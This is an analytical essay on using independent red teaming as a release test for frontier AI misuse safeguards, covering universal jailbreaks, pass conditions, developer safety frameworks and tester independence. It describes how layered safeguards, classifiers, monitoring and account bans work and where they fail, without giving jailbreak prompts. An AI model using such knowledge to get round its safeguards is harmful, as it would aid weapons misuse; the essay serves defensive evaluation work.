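# Red Teaming as a Release Test for AI Safeguards: Independent Jailbreak Testers and the Standard of Proof

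## Safeguards, jailbreaks and tests before release

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time, can help a virologist plan an experiment or a network administrator find security flaws in a company's software. Much of that help would also be useful to someone preparing a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop users from getting harmful help, and ask red teams to test those safeguards by attacking them. A red team is usually a group of people, but it can also be an automated system that people run.

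Much red teaming is a search for weak spots to fix, but it now also affects whether a model stays on the market. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models released three days earlier. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Developers and governments had no agreed standard for which findings should have such consequences.

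Governments run two of the main outside red teams. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models from the major companies before and after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws that matter to national security. Among private testers, the nonprofit FAR.AI ranks commercial models by how easily their safeguards break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the first edition of that ranking. The company Gray Swan has run an attack competition with AISI. Developers also run bug bounties, which pay independent hackers for reporting jailbreaks.

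### The layers around a deployed model

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards limit what a person with access can get out of the model. Access safeguards keep threat actors from reaching the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear. A threat actor is the kind of attacker the developer wants to stop, described by skill, money and time.

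Suppose a user with a biology degree is trying to grow a dangerous pathogen and asks a model why the culture keeps failing. The user needs an account to ask. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities, so that someone who loses an account will struggle to open another.

The question then passes through an input classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. To build its classifiers, Anthropic listed which uses it prohibits, which may be legitimate but are close to a threat, and which are clearly fine. It then generated synthetic examples of each and trained the classifiers on them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When a classifier blocks a biology question on Fable 5, Anthropic sends the question to a less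 capable model instead.

A question that the input classifier misses goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier reads the question and answer together and can still block the answer.

Once an answer gets out, the remaining layers can only act on the user and on the next attempt. Offline monitoring checks past conversations with slower, more accurate systems than a live chat allows, which shows the developer how often the live layers fail. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer can report the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI's Astra model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from users whom the company rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The developer also trains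 its classifiers on any jailbreak method that worked. Anthropic aims to do this within days to weeks, while the hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours.

A working virologist might send the same question. Anthropic has a vetting process for such users. It checks an organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the rules, then lifts certain classifier blocks while continuing to monitor use.

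Each of these layers misses some attacks, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that users would find it frustrating. A developer could make almost any safeguard test easier to pass by blocking more ordinary work, so a test result means little without the rate of false alarms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish both.

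### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Narrow jailbreaks unblock one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red teaming, Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, which is different from a model saying something toxic once.

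The difference matters because an attacker needs a lot of help. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often has at least one bottleneck step. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come over a long period and many exchanges. For this reason, Anthropic does not design its strictest safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they often block these too.

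The user with the failing culture will have a different problem next week. With only a narrow jailbreak, that user has to find another jailbreak for each new question, and every failed attempt is another chance for monitoring systems to detect the misuse. Someone with a universal jailbreak has to search only once.

Uplift is how much a jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. It depends on the date as well as the model. In July 2026 Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have given an attacker substantial uplift. The same output today would give none, because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift also depends on the quality of the model's answers. Some jailbreaks degrade the model so much that, in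 Anthropic's view, they are unlikely to help anyone.

The many-answers argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a single answer that reveals an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software could be dangerous by itself. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks lets reviewers raise the grade of a narrow jailbreak for that reason.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak. For a bug bounty on its prototype classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI required a success rate above 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the model responds as it would with no restrictions. A method that worked on eight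 questions out of ten would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's. A developer's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

Whom the safeguards are meant to stop also matters. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they define a serious attempt as one that takes more than two weeks of work. Anthropic's strictest safeguards at the time of Claude Opus 4 were meant to stop people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Evidence that safeguards would make such a person give up is much weaker evidence that they would stop a well-funded team of specialists.

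### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. Testers run it on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers everything, or with the safeguards off. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods. Automated question sets and longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent need the fewest resources. Domain experts can also spend time probing the model by hand. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search, take the most time. Researchers have to choose tasks for these studies that are harmless in themselves but still informative about misuse.

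A safeguard test measures what a user can get out of the version of a model that the developer plans to release. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the guarded model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests that person succeeds with and how long it takes. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. Without access to the unguarded model, a tester cannot tell whether an answer is weak because of the safeguards or because the model can do no better. UK AISI asks developers for both the guarded and unguarded versions.

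Until 2025, a capability test could usually settle the question of misuse without a test of the safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) noted that developers relied largely on "inability" arguments, meaning arguments that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question. If a model is that weak, it hardly matters whether someone can jailbreak it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, but it had not determined that it was one and was still running evaluations at release. That summer OpenAI treated first ChatGPT agent and then gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry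 under its own framework.

In at least one case, capability is no longer in doubt. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards, because nobody can argue that it is too weak to help an attacker. Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from people who try to break them.

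### Red teaming to improve and red teaming to certify

Independent testers often work with the developer to improve the product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. From May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, and the two teams met roughly every week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

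OpenAI gave AISI access that no ordinary attacker has, including to the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and turned off account bans so that the testers could keep working. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban on the live service.

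A release gate would be a different use of the same skills. It is a test that stops or changes a release if the safeguards fail. It needs a pass condition, which is a result the parties agree on before testing as proof that the safeguards are sufficient. An early version appears in the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices that included preparing to pause deployment if a model reached a risk threshold without the agreed mitigations. Clymer and colleagues make this a strict rule that the developer does not deploy if the estimated risk is above the threshold.

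A developer can also delay or limit a release instead of stopping it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities first. OpenAI made those decisions itself, under its own framework.

The AISI collaboration had no such condition and, for its purpose, did not need one. Every jailbreak that AISI found was useful to both sides, and the system changed after each round. This also makes the results hard to use as proof, because a list of flaws that the developer has since fixed does not show how long the next one would take to find. To measure that, someone has to attack the final version, and the developer has to accept that a successful attack may delay the launch. A developer that welcomed jailbreaks earlier may hope, a week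 before launch, that its red team finds none.

In 2024, UK AISI thought the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The GovAI report concluded in June 2026 that there was still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It also found that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards closest to the model rather than the whole stack, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

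## Stating what the test must prove

A release gate needs a claim that a test can show to be true or false. Developers' usage policies mostly consist of rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, and a red team cannot test whether such a rule is sufficient. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five steps for getting from such a rule to a decision. The developer states a requirement, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether all of this is enough. The paper comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

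### From a policy sentence to a requirement

In AISI's example of the first step, the rule that users "are not allowed to" carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" them from doing so. This moves the duty from the user to the developer, who can now fail to meet it. The requirement is still too broad to test, because no safeguard stops every conceivable user, so AISI also recommends naming the threat actors and the assumptions.

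Take a hypothetical developer whose policy forbids using its model for biological weapons. Its requirement might read:

> A person with an undergraduate science degree, working alone with at most $30,000 and an ordinary paid account, cannot get sustained, accurate help from the model making and releasing a pathogen that could kill many people, beyond what internet search and other public tools provide.

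The first half describes the attacker testers should imitate, with the budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice attacker. The second half defines the harm. The word "sustained" means that testers should look for a universal jailbreak, and the comparison with public tools means that the requirement covers only uplift.

In setting this requirement, the developer also assumes that nobody has stolen the model, which AISI treats as a separate security problem. It assumes that a banned user needs time to get a new account, that no working jailbreak circulates publicly for longer than it takes to fix, and that the classifiers run on every product through which this person could reach the model. Any of these assumptions could be false even if no tester breaks the safeguards, so someone has to check them separately.

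The second step is the safeguards plan, which here would list every layer, from identity checks to retraining classifiers. AISI accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.

The plan matters because a test result only covers what the testers attacked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly separates what biological evaluations examine from what their findings can establish (*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, 2026). Evaluators might examine a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the change in what people can do once they have AI. When AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 with account bans switched off, it learned a lot about the classifiers but could only estimate whether a real attacker would have kept an account long enough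 to finish.

For the third step, evidence, AISI lists red teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. A dataset of harmful requests can measure how often the hypothetical developer's classifiers miss familiar kinds of question. A red team is needed to test whether a determined person can get through, and the identity checks need a separate test in which testers try to return after a ban. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Assessment alone is the weaker check, because a reviewer of the developer's results cannot know what an untried attack would have done.

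In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessment, because safeguards that hold at launch can fail when new jailbreaks appear. The hypothetical developer might repeat the attack every three months, and whenever it changes the model or someone reports a universal jailbreak.

The fifth step is the decision. The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification, which AISI would like it to share with outsiders for critique and perhaps publish with redactions. AISI does not specify how much evidence is enough, so a developer could follow all five steps without naming a result that would have stopped the release. AISI returned to this problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated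 level.

### Four possible pass conditions

The simplest pass condition is that testers find no universal jailbreak within a fixed amount of effort. For the example above, the developer and the testers might agree on ten people working 40 hours each. Both sides can write this condition down in advance, the result is a yes or no, and the format fits how red teams already work.

The weakness of this condition is that the result depends on the testers as much as on the safeguards. A developer that hires a weak team is more likely to pass. Hours are also an inconsistent measure when software does some of the testing. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026 that it had met its goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that at least matches all its bug bounty participants combined. Four hundred hours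 of testing with such a tool is a much harder test than 400 hours without it. The condition also ignores narrow jailbreaks, which is a serious omission for cybersecurity.

A second option is to require that breaking the safeguards take at least a set amount of money or skilled working time. The developer can compare this figure with the threat actor's budget. If the person in the example has $30,000 and a break costs $200,000, the safeguards have a margin, and the developer can see whether that margin shrinks from one model to the next. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard.

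Testers only observe the cost of a jailbreak when they find one. If they spend $200,000 and find nothing, they have only a lower bound, and it applies only to attackers about as skilled as they are. The cost can also fall suddenly. Finding the first universal jailbreak may take months, but if the finder publishes it, the next attacker can use it for almost nothing. A cost floor therefore has to include an assumption about how quickly the developer notices and closes a published jailbreak.

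Clymer and colleagues use a third condition, that the estimated risk of large-scale harm from misuse stays below a threshold. Of the four conditions, this is the closest to what people care about. It covers all the safeguards, including bans and fast repairs, so a developer whose classifiers can be broken could still pass if it catches attackers early enough. It can also account for how many people are likely to attempt misuse.

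But someone has to estimate the inputs, and a developer that chooses its own estimates can change the result a lot. Nobody knows, for example, how many people with a science degree will attempt a biological attack next year. Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that the developer needs one month to notice a growing risk and respond, and they acknowledge that this month is "an arbitrary stand-in" for a real developer's conservative estimate. However carefully a developer calculates risk from red-team results, the calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for figures like this one.

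The last option is to require a minimum set of defences, such as classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks and a bug bounty. An inspector can confirm that these exist without being good at jailbreaking, and can check a month later whether they are still running. A small developer can read the list and know what to build.

But having a classifier is little evidence that it works well, and experts disagree about which safeguards should be on the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted biological safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), but declined to name an ideal combination because researchers are still studying how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack. A fixed list can also go out of date, and a developer could end up maintaining a defence because the rule still names it, even though it no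 longer stops anyone.

These conditions work better together than as alternatives. Inspecting the defences is cheap and can come first, since there is little point in paying experts to attack a system whose monitoring is not running. The red team then tests whether finding a universal jailbreak takes at least a minimum amount of effort. The risk estimate is most useful for setting that minimum, which the developer should do before it sees the results.

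### How older fields rate resistance to attack

People who test safes against burglary have faced a similar problem. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled attack. For a TL-15 rating, UL's testers attack the door and front face with hand tools, drills, portable electric tools and pressure devices. The safe passes if they can neither open the door nor cut a hole of a set size within 15 minutes. TL-30 doubles the time and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so rests and changes of drill bit do not count.

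A TL-15 rating for a safe specifies the tools used in the attack, the part attacked and the time it resists. Buyers know the safe can be broken into, and they combine it with an alarm and a guard who can arrive before that time is up. AI safeguards could work the same way, with account monitoring as the alarm and a ban as the guard. The time needed to break a classifier would then matter mainly relative to the time needed to detect the attempt.

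The comparison fails in one important respect, because a published universal jailbreak lets anyone bypass the model's safeguards until the developer fixes the model, while a burglar who opens one safe still has to drill the next.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. An evaluation laboratory looks for ways to break the product, then rates each attack by adding up points for the time and other resources it needed.

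| What the attack needed | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public information) | 11 (the developer's most closely held secrets) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult to obtain) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) |

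If an attack scores below 10 points, the product does not earn even the lowest rating. If every workable attack scores at least 25, the product earns the top rating, resistance to attackers with "high" potential.

If one expert finds a universal jailbreak in two weeks, using public information, an ordinary account and a normal computer, the attack scores 2 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total is 8, so the safeguards fail. If the same job takes experts from several fields almost six months, the attack scores 17 for time and 8 for expertise, a total of 25.

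Nobody has calibrated these points for AI safeguards, so the totals are only an illustration. Developers could still borrow the practice of breaking effort down into parts such as time, expertise and inside knowledge. Under the Common Criteria, 40 hours of work by a biologist who has never attacked a model would be scored differently from 40 hours by a professional who has read the developer's internal documents. Evaluators of smart cards also score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. For a jailbreak that anyone can copy, the score for repeating it would often be close to zero.

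### What developers' frameworks require

Developers' own safety frameworks are much less specific than this. Anthropic began with something close to a pass condition. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised not to deploy a model at its third safety level if attacks by world-class red-teamers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic did not define "meaningful", but under this promise a red team could in principle stop a release.

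The second version, from October 2024, still required products open to the general public to pass "intensive red-teaming", but accepted access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. It also stopped prescribing particular safeguards and specified the outcome they had to achieve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that, under the earlier policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made "the ultimate determination" of whether the company had the required safeguards.

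Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the industry make a "strong case" that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, the recommended standard is higher, and even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably.

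Anthropic expects to meet the first of these standards but does not guarantee it. Its own plan is to keep protections that include red teaming, bug bounties, access controls, and classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This minimum for classifiers is useful because it is measurable, and the company has published success rates for attacks on the first version. But it compares new classifiers with an old product, and attackers have had time to improve since then.

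So after three years, no red-team result would automatically hold back a release under the policy. Anthropic says it made the changes because it found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and because if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers honesty about constraints better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

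OpenAI also started with a firmer rule. The 2023 version of its framework allowed deployment only of models with a "post-mitigation score" of "medium" or below, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For this score, OpenAI assessed the risk again with the safeguards in place. The cutoff was clear, but OpenAI still had to decide how much credit to give the safeguards.

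OpenAI replaced this in April 2025. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to explain how it would "confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's management makes the decision.

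A reviewer objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify the "level of assurance", and that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment. The criticism is fair for red teaming, because a promise to show that safeguards are sufficient does not establish which test findings would show that they are not. OpenAI may change this, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

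Google DeepMind relies more openly on safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical paper from the company, aims to justify deployments by showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low". Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, the case has to rest on safeguards. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a commentator's comparison of company documents, describes a process in which Google DeepMind assesses the risk before safeguards, adds them, and then assesses and formally accepts the remaining risk. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, corporate governance bodies review and approve the company's response once a model reaches an alert threshold. This approach requires more explicit reasoning than the other two frameworks do, but "tolerably low" still needs to be defined by a number or a test result.

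The wider industry has the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

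Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each threshold for danger, such as a score on a capability test, with a threshold for how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. For red teaming, the second threshold could be a minimum amount of effort to break the safeguards. Most frameworks have some version of the danger threshold but very little on the safeguard threshold.

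### Seven recommendations for a common standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the GovAI report from June 2026, tries to fill in that second half for biology. It recommends that developers:

1. report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false alarms on harmless requests;
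2. report in a standard form how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how capable the model is once they have;
3. judge the safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model;
4. specify how the safeguards must get stronger as uplift grows, even within one capability tier;
5. report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings;
6. introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science;
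7. add other forms of oversight where they relax restrictions for those researchers.

The second recommendation is to give two numbers because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Safeguards that break in a day but leave the attacker with a less capable model may be safer than ones that take a week to break but leave the model fully capable. The fourth recommendation addresses the breadth of the tiers. Two models can both count as "High" capability even if one helps an attacker far more than the other, and a single safeguard standard for the tier would not account for that difference.

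The third recommendation probably changes testing the most. The same model may run in a public chat app, on a cloud platform and in a programme for vetted scientists, with different safeguards in each. A red team that attacks only the chat app tells us little about the safeguards in the other two.

In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in its latest risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Even a perfect red-team result on the public product during those months would not have covered those exchanges. The worked example assumes that the classifiers run everywhere, and an inventory of deployments would have tested that assumption better than any jailbreak.

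GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the different parts of the safeguard stack to show whether a deployment is adequate against a given threat actor, much like a TL rating for an AI product. The framework is still preliminary, and a combined score could hide weak identity checks if the classifier is strong.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Most of these proposals put the initial burden of proof on the developer. In AISI's five steps the developer writes the justification, and in a safety case it has to argue that the risk is low enough. This makes sense because the developer has the unguarded model and the monitoring records, and it earns the money from the launch. Also, if outsiders had to prove danger first, missing evidence would count in favour of release, and a developer would gain by not looking hard for risks.

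In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to an AISI report on an Anthropic model's safeguards. It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and future versions would be delayed. The group is right about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, but it assumes that the test had a pass mark. A TL-15 safe must resist attack with tools for 15 minutes, so one that opens after 20 has passed. Without an agreed condition for passing, a successful jailbreak proves only that a system can be broken, which hardly anyone disputed.

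Developers can reasonably object that nobody can prove a model has no jailbreaks. A rule that demanded such proof would keep every capable model off the market, along with its benefits for medicine and software security. This is a strong argument against an unlimited requirement, but it is much weaker against a requirement like the one in the worked example, which names one kind of attacker with a limited budget, so the developer has to produce only a finite amount of evidence.

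Anthropic's point about competition is harder to answer. A strict burden on one company may just move users to a rival with worse safeguards. That risk is a reason to put the same burden on every frontier developer. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic would also try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and would let one analysis cover a whole category of models.

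After release, the burden of proof should probably be shared. Someone who reports a jailbreak should show that it works and meets the agreed definition of a break. The developer should then have to fix it or show that it does not matter for the threat actor in question. Without this division, any screenshot of a bad answer could be grounds for withdrawing a model, or a developer could dismiss a serious finding as narrow. No such division existed in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, US officials who feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards "improvised", and their concerns went through informal channels.

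Someone other than the party that carries the burden of proof must also judge whether it has been met. Laws now attach some duties to company frameworks, but under Anthropic's current policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that could automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, asks for a review. A model that raises only biological risks could therefore go on sale without one. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop the release.

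## Choosing the testers and protecting their independence

A developer knows its own safeguards better than anyone and can start attacking them months before launch, but it loses money if the launch is delayed. Outside testers have less to lose if the safeguards fail, though they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for income. Before a test can decide whether a product is released, the two sides have to agree on who runs it, how much help the developer gives the testers and who may publish the result.

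### What each kind of tester can vouch for

The developer's own staff may be the strongest attackers, because they have the unguarded model, the monitoring logs and, at Anthropic at least, a powerful in-house method for finding jailbreaks. If they report breaking the safeguards, that is credible grounds for failing the model, since the finding goes against their employer's interest. But a report that they found nothing is not enough on its own to pass the model, because outsiders have only the company's word for how hard the staff tried.

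Government institutes can assess risks using national security information that private testers lack, which UK AISI sees as a particular advantage. An institute can credibly report that its people, imitating a specified threat actor, failed to break one version of a model in a set number of weeks. It cannot vouch for later changes, and it can only test the models it receives. A US request to withhold models from AISI shows that access can depend on politics as well as on the developer.

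Nonprofits can compare developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, another AI safety nonprofit. FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer, so it is hard to accuse of favouring one. But it has little power over how developers respond to its findings. They listen, then dispute how severe the findings are, choose their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

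Companies that run attack competitions, such as Gray Swan, can have many people attack the same target at once and document how many took part, for how long and with what result. But a firm that sells tests to developers has a commercial reason not to become known for blocking launches, so its verdict is more credible if someone other than the developer chooses the firm and sets the pass condition.

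Bounty participants bring habits and ideas that a small professional team may not have. A successful submission is good evidence of a flaw, but a bounty that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because participants choose how much time to spend and the best testers may not have applied. For any of these testers, somebody also has to estimate how often they miss a flaw.

An independent team that uses the developer's own attack tools is probably the best choice for a release test. The developer's staff would search for jailbreaks first and hand over what they found. The independent team would then attack the final version and decide whether it met the pass condition.

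### Time, and the version under test

In its early estimates, UK AISI allowed a few days for automated tests and one to two weeks for tests with manual work, such as developing new attacks. Full red teaming by experts could take several weeks. AISI planned to start the slower tests when the quick ones produced something concerning. This approach saves effort in capability testing, but it is risky for safeguards, because the developer has probably already trained its classifiers on the familiar attacks that a quick test would try. AISI considered it an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones.

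Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a model's developer is using it internally. The final version is still the right one to attack when testing for misuse by customers, but testers need more than a few days with it.

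The developer may also change the safeguards after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic had changed Fable 5 so that it blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic did this to reduce false alarms and still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so the change may have helped attackers very little. But a red-team result from the launch would describe a stricter system than the one people were using two months later.

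Outsiders can detect some of these changes without the developer's permission. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has a set of 542 biology prompts called BioTIER, some hazardous and some harmless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs on models from ten developers between early October and early November, and found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. BioTIER measures refusals, so it cannot show whether a jailbreak would work, but a change this large is a good reason to repeat the red-team test.

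The tested version also includes the software around the model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI model host Hugging Face, warned that a tester who examines only the model may miss the effect of the tools that turn it into an agent. She also said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

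### How much help to give the testers

Suppose two equally skilled teams each spend 400 hours testing the same safeguards. The first team knows nothing about how the classifiers work and uses ordinary accounts, which the developer bans when it notices suspicious requests. The second team sees the classifier's score for every attempt, keeps its accounts no matter what it submits, and can compare each answer with one from the model without safeguards.

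If both teams get a null result, meaning they don't find the kind of jailbreak they were looking for, the second team's result is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work. The first team may have spent half its time opening new accounts, and it may have given up on a promising method because it could not see that it was close. A real attacker with less help than the second team should usually do worse.

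If both teams succeed after 40 hours, the first team's success is more alarming because it comes close to showing directly what an outsider can do. The second team's success shows that the classifiers have a weakness, but not that an outsider would find it in 40 hours, or at all before losing access. Helping testers makes a null result more convincing, but it also makes a successful break less like a real attack.

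Developers and testers can get some of both by adding help in stages. The testers start as outsiders whose accounts can be banned, and record how far they get. The developer then exempts them from bans, tells them about the safeguards and finally gives them the unguarded model, while the testers note which kind of help they needed for any break. Afterwards they try to repeat a successful attack from an ordinary account. This tests whether monitoring would catch someone who already has the jailbreak, but not how hard the jailbreak would be to discover.

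If there is time for only one kind of test, a release gate should probably use the one that gives testers more help. Former employees can reveal how a classifier works, and attackers learn to get around bans. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers know a system's design for the same reason. After the test, the developer can argue that a particular break needed help no attacker would have, and the testers can check that argument.

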